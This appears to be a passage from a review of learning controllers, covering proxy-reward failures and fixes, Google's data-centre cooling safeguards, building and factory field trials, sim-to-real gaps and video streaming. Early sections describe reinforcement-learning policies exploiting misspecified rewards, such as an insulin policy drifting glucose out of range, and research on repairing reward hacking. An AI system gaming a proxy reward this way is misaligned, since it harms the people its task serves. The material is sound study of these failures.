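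It is easy to stop a controller from choosing a busy press because everyone knows that the action is invalid. In other cases, Laidlaw and colleagues point out, constraints only move the difficulty from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints, since someone has to think of them and set the limits.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues limit the optimisation instead. They assume that the designer has a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Training may then improve the proxy score, but it loses points for reaching situations that the base policy seldom reaches. They proved that

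true gain ≥ (1/r)·[ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ]

Each gain is the new policy's improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, and r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. The quantity χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take there. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

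The simulations gave these true scores, in thousands, where a score closer to zero is better:

| Training | Traffic | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Penalising only unusual actions did not help the simulated patient. A policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step, and the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

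These results are probably better than a designer could expect in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true score, but a designer who lacks the true reward cannot choose this way or calculate r. The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to.

An easier precaution would be to compare a finished policy with a trusted one and flag it if the two behave too differently. Pan and colleagues tested three such detectors on five sets of policies. They measured how often each detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one. Random scores would do this 50 per cent of the time, and every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one set.

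### Audits and corrections from people

Knox and colleagues' comparison of the parked and crashed cars is one of eight checks they propose for auditing a reward. Others look for missing terms, terms that count the same thing twice, and shaping that isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. An audit needs no training runs, and simple arithmetic was enough to find faults in seven of the nine driving rewards. But it works only for outcomes the auditor thinks to compare. The traffic reward would pass a comparison between a jammed highway and a flowing one, and the auditor would find its fault only by considering the blocked ramp.

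People can also correct a reward after seeing what it produces. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the resulting policy does not meet the user's expectations, and uses questions to work out what the user meant. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with the designer's faulty reward and trains a policy on it. A person compares runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy and says which are better. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the reward, which mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the person disliked. The process then repeats with the corrected reward.

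In tests on traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a small grid world, the method matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learn a whole reward from people's choices, and usually needed fewer comparisons. It also beat the approach of staying close to the reference policy, which in these tests was often too poor to be a good guide. In traffic control, its lead was not statistically significant.

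These tests simulated people with a formula that chose between runs according to the true reward, with some random errors. Real users may be less consistent, and in the grid world doubling the randomness made the results worse. When the researchers trained new insulin policies for much longer on the repaired reward, performance eventually deteriorated. The longer training produced behaviour that had not appeared during the repair, so the corrections did not cover it.

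### Evidence from physical machines

All the trained policies in these studies ran in simulators. The experiments show that faulty rewards can cause these failures and that some remedies work when the true reward is known and available for checking. They do not show how often operators of real plants encounter such failures, or whether the remedies would still work with worn actuators and faulty sensors.

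Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, reviews the use of learned policies on real particle accelerators, where they steer and stabilise beams under hard safety constraints. Operators can directly measure much of what they want, such as how much of the beam gets through or how stable its orbit is, so the reward is less likely to rely on a misleading proxy than it would be for a goal like good traffic flow. Anzalone still lists reward design among the field's open challenges, along with safety and the move from simulation to real equipment.

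## Cooling plants and heated buildings, 2014 to 2026

Most of the reward for a controller that heats or cools a building is easy to write, because the owner wants to use less energy and a meter measures it. The limits that keep people comfortable and machines undamaged are much harder to write down. Since 2016, engineers have tried learning controllers in data centres, commercial buildings, a house and a research factory. In most of these trials, the learning controller only chose settings, such as a water temperature, while the existing control system applied them and could take back control if something went wrong.

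### Google's data centres

In a large data centre, fans blow hot air from the servers over coils carrying cold water. Pumps carry the warmed water to chillers, which work like refrigerators, and to cooling towers, which cool water by evaporation. Running the towers harder increases their power use but reduces that of the chillers, and the best balance depends on the weather and the load.

Google measures the efficiency of its data centers by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. In 2014 Jim Gao of Google published a white paper on predicting this ratio. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) reports that Gao's work showed that better water-temperature settings could improve PUE.

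Two years later, Google (2016) announced a system that recommended settings to its operators. Engineers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict future PUE. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommendations that would break operating limits. In a test on a live data centre, the energy used for cooling fell by up to 40 per cent.

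The 40 per cent figure applies to cooling alone. Google reported that the PUE overhead, meaning all the energy that doesn't go to the computers, fell by 15 per cent, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. If the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, cooling takes 4.5 of those 12. Cutting that by 40 per cent saves 1.8 units, which lowers the building's total from 112 to 110.2, or by 1.6 per cent.

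The operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying them out took too much effort. So Google let the system act directly, as *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads the sensors, predicts the results of many possible combinations of settings and sends the best permitted one to the data centre.

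Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two of them, a confidence estimate and a double check, screen each action in three steps before anything changes in the plant:

1. The program estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. It checks the chosen action against a list of limits that the operators have written.
3. The data centre's local control system checks the action again, against its own limits.

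The other six safeguards are continuous monitoring, constant communication between the cloud and the plant, an automatic return to a neutral state if the program breaks a limit, a smooth transfer so that the settings don't jump, conventional rules as a backup, and a human override. The confidence estimate comes from the neural networks, which may all be wrong in the same way, but the local check doesn't depend on them.

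Google also limited the program to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, which gave up some savings for safety. The energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data. Because these figures are based on a comparison with past performance, other changes at the sites may have contributed to the savings. The figures also aren't comparable with the 40 per cent from 2016, which came from switching the recommendations on and off at one site.

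In 2018 Google was therefore using the controller routinely in several data centres, but in restricted form. The evidence about its use today is weaker. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system in the present tense as operating across Google's global fleet, but dates this deployment from 2016, when Google had reported a test on one data centre and a plan to expand. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 40 per cent figure the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that such figures may give operators little idea of what they could save at their own sites.

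### Three hours of experiments on a server floor

Lazic and colleagues worked on a different part of a Google data centre, the server floor. Dozens of air-handling units cooled it, each with a fan and a water valve. Each unit had its own PID controller, so some units could do little work while others ran at full capacity. The controllers also regulated the temperature of the air leaving each unit, although the important temperature is that of the air reaching the servers.

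The replacement was a form of model predictive control (MPC) that learned its own model. It first moved every fan and valve at random, in small steps within a safe range, and fitted a linear model to the results. It then used the model to plan all the units' actions together, replanning every 30 seconds. The random movements took three hours, whereas setting up the controls of a new floor normally took weeks.

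The researchers also tested whether the random movements were necessary. They fitted a second model to a week of records from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data as the first model had. They fitted a third to three hours of data from a controller that always took the best action according to its current model, as the self-tuning regulators of the 1970s did. They then used each model to control the floor for about a day. When the floor was close to its targets, the average costs were 110 for the model from random movements, 118 for the model from PID records and 140 for the third model. The model from random movements also had the lowest cost at every combination of server load and water temperature they compared.

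This is the same excitation problem that adaptive controllers had in the 1980s. The PID controllers had kept the floor so steady that their records contained little information about what the fans and valves could do. Once the model was in control, Lazic and colleagues also avoided training it on too much steady data by updating it with a new measurement only if its prediction was wrong by more than twice the usual error.

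The new controller cost 6 per cent less to run than the PID controllers when it had the same targets, and about 9 per cent less when it regulated the air reaching the servers. But the researchers compared single days of the new controller with one week of the PID controllers, and the PID controllers were cheaper when the load was light and the water was cool. The researchers note that a precise figure would need a longer experiment.

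### Two commercial buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the data-centre method to ordinary buildings. They worked with Trane, which supplies building controls. The two sites were a chiller plant that cooled several university buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane's existing controller followed fixed rules about which machines to run and at what settings.

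Every five minutes the new program evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The program measured the uncertainty of these predictions by how much the networks disagreed.

Suppose the chilled water must not rise above 7.0 degrees. The networks predict 6.8 degrees for two combinations, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The program adds the standard deviation to the prediction, so it keeps the first combination (6.9) and rejects the second (7.1). It treats energy the same way. It prefers a combination with a prediction of 500 kW and a standard deviation of 10 to one with a prediction of 490 kW and a standard deviation of 30, because 510 is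 less than 520.

The program instead subtracted the uncertainty in 5 per cent of its decisions. The second combination then looked better, at 460 against 490, and trying it would show whether it was. These exploratory actions also had to pass the checks on limits. Throughout the trials, the engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far.

A cooling plant uses more energy on a hot day, whichever controller runs it. To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues therefore alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

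The new program used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with the previous year, and Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, which made savings harder to achieve. Part of the saving came from making the cooling towers work harder so that the chillers could work less. The program also learned to correct for faulty sensors. When one chiller's sensor read about one degree too high, the program raised that chiller's setpoint by the same amount.

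The trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons. Savings were smaller in hot weather under high load, because the machines were then near full capacity and the program had few options. Savings might therefore be smaller in a year with a long, hot summer.

Before the trials, the engineers and the building managers wrote down 59 limits on the program's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. The managers had never had to write such limits before. They could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance.

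Some of the limits were too tight. At times they conflicted, so none of the 100,000 combinations satisfied them all and control went back to Trane's rules. Several times the engineers found Trane's controller taking actions that the new program's limits ruled out, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits during the trials. Trane's controller also broke some of the written limits, which suggests that the list did not describe how the managers ran the buildings.

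To protect the chillers, the program could not switch them on and off more than once every two hours. Switching one off therefore required a forecast of whether the others could handle the cooling load for two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers wrote rules to choose the number of chillers and left the other settings to the networks.

Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict the historical data well without using them, but such a network was useless for choosing settings. The engineers wrote dozens of tests based on physical knowledge, for example that running a second chiller at a light load should raise energy use. They selected 50 of the 176 available measurements by hand, and accepted networks with a larger average error if they passed more of the tests. In the end they trained the networks only on data from the new program,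 although Trane's controller had produced about ten times as much.

Luo and colleagues could not test how much each change contributed, because each comparison would have needed weeks on the real plant. The 9 and 13 per cent figures therefore reflect the combined effect of neural networks, handwritten rules and a team of specialists. Trane's controller also stayed in place and took over automatically if the program went too far past a limit or found no permitted action. Someone at Trane then had to turn a switch to bring the program back.

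### One house, two winters

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test of each method in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. A heat pump warmed the house, with less efficient electric heaters as a backup. The occupants wanted 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C the rest of the day.

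Every hour, each controller planned a day ahead and sent a new setpoint to the thermostat. Both used a simple model in which the house stores heat and loses it through its walls. An engineer fitted the MPC controller's model in stages, and it then stayed fixed. Twice a day, this controller adjusted the weight it gave discomfort to keep the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10 per cent.

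The researchers had planned to use an existing reinforcement-learning method called Gnu-RL, but it didn't work in practice, so they modified it heavily to make Ibex-RL. Like the other controller, Ibex-RL contained an MPC planner, but it learned the planner's model and cost-function weights automatically. To give it a safe start, the researchers first trained it to imitate the old thermostat using a month of records. It then adjusted itself from experience, usually once a day.

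| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for the difference between indoors and outdoors | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |

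The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. All four exclude zero, which is good evidence that each controller used less energy than the thermostat. Judging which controller was better requires the difference between their savings, which in the third row is 2.8 percentage points in favour of reinforcement learning. The 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from 25 points in favour of reinforcement learning to almost 20 points in favour of MPC. If the controllers were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as 2.8 points about 80 per cent of the time.

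The intervals are wide because only 23 days of data were usable for each controller. On a day that averages zero degrees outdoors, the fitted lines give about 51 kWh for the thermostat, 42.0 for MPC and 40.5 for reinforcement learning. The difference between MPC and reinforcement learning is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between days.

MPC ran in early 2023, interleaved with the thermostat, but reinforcement learning ran in early 2025. If the occupants' habits or the house itself changed in between, any resulting difference would look like an effect of the controller. The confidence intervals don't include this kind of error, and testing for more days would not remove it.

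The order also depends on what counts as a saving. The third row includes savings from letting the house get colder, which the fourth row excludes. Much of the saving from reinforcement learning disappears in the fourth row, where MPC saves more, though again the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

The occupants reported discomfort three times while a reinforcement learning controller ran the heating. The first report came on the second day, after the controller had let the house cool. By then it had already begun to give more weight to comfort. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 degrees, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time of day. The controller had met its specification both times, but the occupants' written preferences did not accurately describe what they found comfortable.

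By the end of the month, the controller's learned model implied that sunshine cooled the house, which is physically impossible. The thermostat had held the temperature nearly constant in most of the training data, so the data contained little evidence about what warmed the house. The MPC model was fitted to data from an earlier winter, when the occupants had lowered the temperature every night, and those daily changes provided enough information.

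Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing MPC in another house would take about nine days and installing reinforcement learning about six, including four days in each case for sensors and connections. These estimates are judgements based on a single house. They assume that past data are already available, and they leave out maintenance. Failures in the thermostat's online connection or the measurements interrupted the reinforcement-learning trial five times, and each took between half a day and two days to fix. A few such repairs would use up the three days that reinforcement learning saves during installation.

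### A factory heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two gas engines produce heat and electricity, a boiler produces heat alone, and a tank stores hot water. A good controller would run the engines when electricity is expensive and store the heat until the factory needs it.

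A policy trained in simulation replaced the factory's rule-based controller for a three-day trial. The simulator was fairly accurate, with errors of 5 to 6 per cent in total gas and electricity use over a two-day check. If the water in a buffer tank became too hot or too cold, the rule-based controller resumed control until the water temperature was back in range.

| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
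|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (degrees) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Engine running time per start (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the learned policy was better than the rules on everything except engine wear, which rises with the number of starts. In the real factory it was better only on carbon dioxide, and the shortfall in temperature was three times as large. Three days is a short test, and the tanks started at different temperatures for the two controllers. But the simulator's inaccuracy was not the only problem, because in both settings the policy kept switching the storage tank between filling and emptying, never used the second engine and took no advantage of changing electricity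 prices.

Lademann and colleagues trace such problems to choices that designers make before any learning starts:

- **Measurements.** Three temperature sensors cannot show exactly how much heat a tank holds. The policy also received no forecasts of demand or prices, so it could not prepare for them.
- **Actions.** The designers gave each machine three options instead of a continuous range. This made operation more stable but may have excluded the best solution.
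- **Simulator.** Building and checking one takes a great deal of work, and the work starts again when the factory adds a machine or changes its electricity contract.
- **Reward.** Operating cost is in euros, but someone has to choose how many euros a degree of missing heat or an extra engine start is worth.
- **Time horizon.** Heat stored in the morning may pay off only in the evening, so the policy has to value distant rewards.
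- **Frequency of decisions.** Frequent decisions capture fast changes but put more steps between an action and its reward.
- **Acceptance.** Operators may distrust a controller that behaves quite unlike the rules they know, even if it performs well.

The same discount per step gives a shorter time horizon when decisions are more frequent. The policy acted every three minutes, or 480 times a day. If each step reduced the value of later rewards by 1 per cent, a euro saved a day later would count for 0.99⁴⁸⁰ euros, or less than one cent. With hourly decisions, it would count for 79 cents. A designer who chose the discount without considering the time step could therefore give savings from the storage tank almost no weight.

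### Why small demonstrations overstate savings

The house and the factory network were complete systems, so their meters recorded everything the controller affected. Most field trials in commercial buildings have covered only some of the rooms. In February 2026 Khabbazi and Kircher calculated the error that partial coverage causes, using the two-zone building in Indiana whose optimised zone seemed to save 18 per cent.

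In that building, each degree of temperature difference moves 45 watts through the optimised zone's outside walls and 90 watts through the walls it shares with its neighbour. If the controller lowers the zone's temperature by one degree, the zone's heating falls by 135 watts. But 90 of those watts now come from the neighbouring zone, whose heating has to replace them. The building saves only the 45 watts that no longer escape outdoors, so the zone's meter shows three times the true saving.

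When energy prices change slowly, the overestimate as a fraction of the true saving is

(heat flow per degree to the neighbours) / (heat flow per degree to the outdoors)

For a square room with n outside walls and no heat flow through the floor or ceiling, the overestimate equals (4/n − 1)·β, where β is how many times more easily heat passes through an inside wall than through an outside wall of the same size. With β = 2, the overestimate is 200 per cent for a corner room, which has two outside walls, as in the example. For a room with one outside wall, it is 600 per cent, so an apparent saving of 14 per cent of that room's heating would be a true saving of 2 per cent. Better insulation on the outside of the building increases the error because it raises β.

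Researchers noticed heat flowing between test rooms and their neighbours in the early 1990s, and in 2002 one group extended its controller to the whole building for this reason. Many later trials ignored the problem. Khabbazi and Kircher correct for this heat flow using the measured room temperatures and an estimate of how easily heat passes through each wall. Their method doesn't require an estimate of how much energy the building would have used under the old controller, but the wall estimates are hard to get right, and the method doesn't cover savings from lower peaks in demand. They have derived it mathematically and illustrated it in simulation, but have not yet tested it in a real building.

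### Why few buildings use learning controllers

Khabbazi and Kircher think owners have been slow to adopt advanced controllers partly because they doubt that simulated savings will appear in practice. There are few real trials to reassure them. Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested most reinforcement-learning controllers for buildings only in simulation. The exceptions they cite include trials in one office room, on one floor of an office building, and on the hot-water systems of 20 houses. For heating and cooling in homes, Mulayim and colleagues counted only 43 days of earlier trials, 30 of them from a single study. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues found 104 papers on field trials, but these cover model predictive control (MPC) as well as reinforcement learning.

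The trials that did take place often had problems outside the learning algorithm. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial test building where predictive control saved more than 50 per cent and reinforcement learning saved 48 per cent. Many of the failures there came from communication errors between the controller and the building. At Luo and colleagues' sites, some sensors were stuck at one value, and others reported values in different units from the limits the engineers had written.

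A lost command does more harm to a controller that keeps learning. Suppose a house's controller sends a setpoint of 20 degrees, but the message is lost and the thermostat stays at 18. A fixed controller loses one hour of control, but a learning controller may also record that the house stayed cold at a setpoint of 20 degrees, and so underestimate the power of the heating. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from the result.

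Even when the message arrived, the controllers could influence the heat pump only indirectly, through the thermostat. They planned how much power the heat pump should use, but the thermostat accepted only a temperature, in steps of half a degree. It also measured the temperature in a different place and often switched the heating off earlier than the controllers had predicted. The model then learned from actions that had not happened as planned.

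Working through existing controls also requires no access to the manufacturer's software and leaves the warranty intact. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four uses of reinforcement learning in a building: tuning an existing PID loop, replacing the loop, working together with MPC, and choosing setpoints for the loops below it. The paper criticises the habit of treating reinforcement learning as PID's successor, because each use requires different measurements, models and authority over the equipment. Google's cooling controller and the trials in the commercial buildings and the house all left the lower loops in place.

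Cost may be the largest obstacle in homes. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a day of an engineer's work costs more than $1,000, as much as a typical house would save on energy in several years. Neither controller would pay for itself in a reasonable time if it needed six or nine days of this work, so installation would have to become almost automatic.

Data centres spend far more on cooling, and companies already sell learning controllers to them. Phaidra (2026) says that its reinforcement-learning agent controls liquid cooling for AI computers in working data centres, and that the cloud company CoreWeave is extending it to its whole liquid-cooled fleet. The agent monitors the computers' power use and increases the cooling before the liquid warms up. In Phaidra's tests with sudden loads, the temperature overshot its target by 75 to 80 per cent less than under well-tuned PID control. But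 the PID controllers reacted only to the liquid's temperature. A conventional controller that also measured the computers' power could start cooling early too, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from learning.

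## Controllers trained in simulation, 2017 to 2026

The heating policy in Darmstadt beat the factory's rules in simulation but did worse than them on the real machines. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. They still train policies in simulators because reinforcement learning needs more practice than most real plants can provide, and because practice wears out real machines. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Candido (2020) recounts how Loon, an Alphabet company that flew balloons carrying internet equipment, trained a navigation policy on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. Loon's real balloons had flown about one million hours in total.

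Training in simulation suits recurring tasks because, as Anzalone points out, designers can train a policy once and use it many times. The trained network can also choose an action within microseconds, faster than methods that search for the best action each time.

However, training can at best find the optimal policy for the simulator. Suppose a machine is a distance x from its target, and at each step the controller moves it by k times that distance:

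x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

In this simulator the best gain is k = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. Now suppose that on the real machine each command takes effect one step late:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

With k = 1, an error of 1 on the real machine is followed by errors of 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. A gain of 0.45 would settle the real machine well, but it looks worse than k = 1 in the simulator because it leaves 55 per cent of the error after each step. More training in the simulator only brings the gain closer to 1, which fails on the real machine.

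### A pole that fell over in the laboratory

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the gap on a standard laboratory machine, a motorised cart with a pole hinged to it. The controller sets the motor's voltage to keep the pole upright and the cart near the middle of its track. Xu and Tran trained one policy on a detailed model of the machine and another on a simplified model that left out the damping (resistance to motion) of the cart and hinge, the rotational energy of the motor, and part of the pole's rotational energy. The simplified model also replaced the remaining equations with linear approximations that hold near the upright position.

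Both policies were small neural networks of the same design. Each earned one point for every hundredth of a second that the cart stayed within 20 cm of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians (11 degrees) of upright. The training target was 1,950 points in a row, or 19.5 seconds of balancing.

Both policies succeeded in simulation. The policy from the simplified model also balanced the pole when Xu and Tran simulated it on the detailed model, though the cart went slightly past its 20 cm limit. On the real cart, it failed in three of five runs. The pole fell after 5 seconds in one run, and the cart left the track after about 4 seconds in another and almost 30 in a third. In the other two, the pole stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy from the detailed model balanced the real pole and recovered when someone tapped it up to 14 degrees off vertical,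 though more slowly from taps in one direction.

To look for the cause, Xu and Tran calculated how strongly each of the model's 12 physical parameters affected the motion. For a parameter p with an expected value p*, the sensitivity of a quantity z, such as the cart's position, is

s = (∂z/∂p)·p*

so a 1 per cent error in p changes z by about s/100. They ranked the parameters by an overall measure based on these sensitivities, with 1 as the most influential. All the rankings below come from simulations of the detailed model:

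| Parameter | Rank with the policy from the simplified model | Rank with the policy from the detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Motor's voltage constant | 2 | 5 |
| Cart damping (omitted) | 5 | 9 |
| Pole length | 6 | 1 |
| Motor inertia (omitted) | 10 or 11 | 10 |
| Hinge damping (omitted) | 12 | 11 |

All three omitted parameters had little influence when no controller was running, so leaving them out looked reasonable. Cart damping became important only under the policy trained without it. This is an example of Anderson's point that a model is valid only for some controllers.

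Xu and Tran conclude that the missing cart damping contributed significantly to the failures, but their results suggest that it was not the only cause. The policy that failed in the laboratory had balanced the pole in the detailed simulation, which included cart damping. The real cart must therefore have differed from the detailed model too, perhaps through sensor noise, delays or a motor constant slightly different from the manufacturer's figure. Xu and Tran did not run an experiment that restored only the cart damping. They also trained only one policy on each model, so some of the difference between the policies could be due to luck in training.

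A broader simulation would have given some warning. Xu and Tran simulated 80,979 combinations of starting position and speed, many of them far from upright and at rest. When tested on the detailed model, the policy from the simplified model stabilised the pole from 20 per cent of these starts, and the other policy from 57 per cent. Because the researchers chose many starts close to ones that had already succeeded, these percentages are not the odds of success in ordinary use. But they show a weakness that was not visible in a few simulated runs from near the upright position.

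### Training on many simulators

Designers who do not know which simulator is right can train the policy on many. In domain randomisation, the program randomly draws uncertain quantities, such as a mass or a delay, before each trial and trains the policy to do well on average.

Suppose half the trials in the earlier example have no delay and half have a delay of one step. If the cost is the sum of the squared errors, the best single gain is about 0.54. It gives up some speed in return for tolerating more kinds of machine:

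| Real delay | Gain of 1, trained with no delay | Gain of 0.54, trained with both delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | Error gone in one step | Error roughly halves each step |
| One step | Oscillates for ever | Settles |
| Two steps | Error grows | Settles slowly |
| Three steps | Error grows | Error grows |

The randomised training happens to produce a policy that works with a delay of two steps, which never occurred in training, but not with a delay of three. Training on a wider range of delays would lower the gain and slow the response on every machine. A policy with a memory can avoid part of this compromise, because it can infer the delay from the machine's response to the first few commands. Xu and Tran cite earlier work in which a network with a memory, trained on randomised versions of a crude model, worked on real hardware.

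Randomisation varies only what the simulator contains. Randomising the masses in Xu and Tran's simplified model, for example, would not have added the missing damping. Designers also have to choose the ranges. Some methods estimate them from measurements of the real machine, but these methods need a lot of computation when many parameters are uncertain. Where the ranges cover the real conditions, randomisation can also help controllers cope with faults. Anzalone finds evidence from particle accelerators that policies trained over a range of conditions lose performance more gradually than classical controllers as the equipment degrades.

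### Pensieve and the Puffer trial

A video-streaming service cuts each programme into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk in several sizes. The viewer's player downloads chunks into a buffer while it shows earlier ones. A larger chunk looks better but takes longer to arrive. The picture stalls if the buffer runs empty. A controller chooses the size of each chunk without knowing how fast the connection will be.

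Pensieve, published in 2017, used a neural network to make this choice. The network was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed recorded connection speeds. Its reward rose with the bitrate (the amount of data per second of video) and fell with stalls and sudden changes in bitrate. In its developers' tests, Pensieve beat existing methods by 12 to 25 per cent.

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, tested Pensieve on the public. Their free website, Puffer, streamed six American television channels live and assigned each viewing session at random to one of several controllers. Viewers didn't know which one they had. The main experiment ran for about eight months of 2019 and included 637,189 streams, totaling 13.1 years of video. The researchers asked Pensieve's developers how to set it up for live television and, on their advice, trained it for longer.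 They trained six versions and used the best.

Pensieve was compared with four other algorithms. One was a simple rule that sets a maximum chunk size according to how full the buffer is, then picks the chunk with the best picture quality within that limit. Two used model predictive control (MPC), with a forecast based on the download speed of the last five chunks. The researchers developed the fourth, Fugu, themselves.

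| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB, higher is better) | Variation in quality (dB, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| Cautious MPC | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |

The buffer rule stalled for about seven seconds an hour and Pensieve for about six, a difference within the margin of error, which was between 13 and 21 per cent for each controller. The buffer rule gave a better picture. Neither Pensieve nor ordinary MPC clearly beat the buffer rule, which researchers usually include only as a baseline.

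Pensieve's lower picture quality comes partly from its reward, which uses bitrate as a proxy for how good the picture looks. Pensieve ranked second on bitrate, behind the buffer rule. Yan and colleagues could not modify Pensieve to use their measure of picture quality, which all the other controllers took into account.

The simulator is another likely cause. It replayed speeds recorded mostly from connections other than those of Puffer's viewers, with a noticeably different range. In January 2020 the researchers trained a new version of Pensieve on speeds recorded from Puffer's viewers and compared it with the original for a month. The new version did better than the original but still significantly worse than the buffer rule and Fugu, so better recordings were not enough. A replayed recording also delivers the same speed whatever the controller does, whereas the speed of a real connection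 depends partly on the size of the chunk and on other traffic.

### Learning only the part that can be checked

Fugu limits learning to a forecast. A neural network predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and a conventional MPC planner uses the predictions to choose the next five chunks. For each chunk the planner counts

score = Q − |change in Q| − 100·(seconds stalled)

where Q is the picture quality in decibels. The network gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of arrival time instead of one best guess, and the planner needs those probabilities. Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video and the last chunk had a quality of 16. A large chunk with a quality of 17 will probably arrive in 1 second, but has a 5 per cent chance of taking 5 seconds, which would cause a 2-second stall. Its expected score is 17 − 1 − 100·0.05·2 = 6. A small chunk with a quality of 15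 that always arrives in time scores 15 − 1 = 14. A planner that knew only the most likely arrival time would give the large chunk 16 and choose it.

When Yan and colleagues ran such a best-guess version on Puffer, it stalled five times as much as the full version, and a version that used a linear forecast instead of a neural network stalled two and a half times as much.

Fugu's network learned from the real service, where every chunk that Puffer sent, whichever controller had chosen it, gave one example of a size and an arrival time. To measure the benefit of real data, the researchers also trained a Fugu network in an emulator, which limited the speed of a local connection to match recorded speeds. With real viewers, this version did far worse than every other controller in the comparison. Both versions used the same planner and network design, so the result is clearer evidence of a sim-to-real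 gap than Pensieve's, where the reward and the learning method also differed.

Reinforcement learning controllers could in principle be trained on real viewers too, but training has to detect how a small change in the controller's choices affects the reward. This is difficult because only 4 per cent of Puffer's streams stalled at all. The researchers calculated that it takes about two years of video to distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15 per cent. A forecast of an arrival time, by contrast, can be checked within seconds.

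The researchers retrained Fugu every day in case the internet changed. Versions trained months earlier and left unchanged did just as well, so the researchers concluded that daily retraining was unnecessary. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that, over almost three years, the daily version stalled 4.17 per cent less than one frozen in February 2019, and its picture quality was 0.17 per cent higher. Puffer has since discontinued the daily version. For this service, using data from real viewers mattered much more than using recent data.

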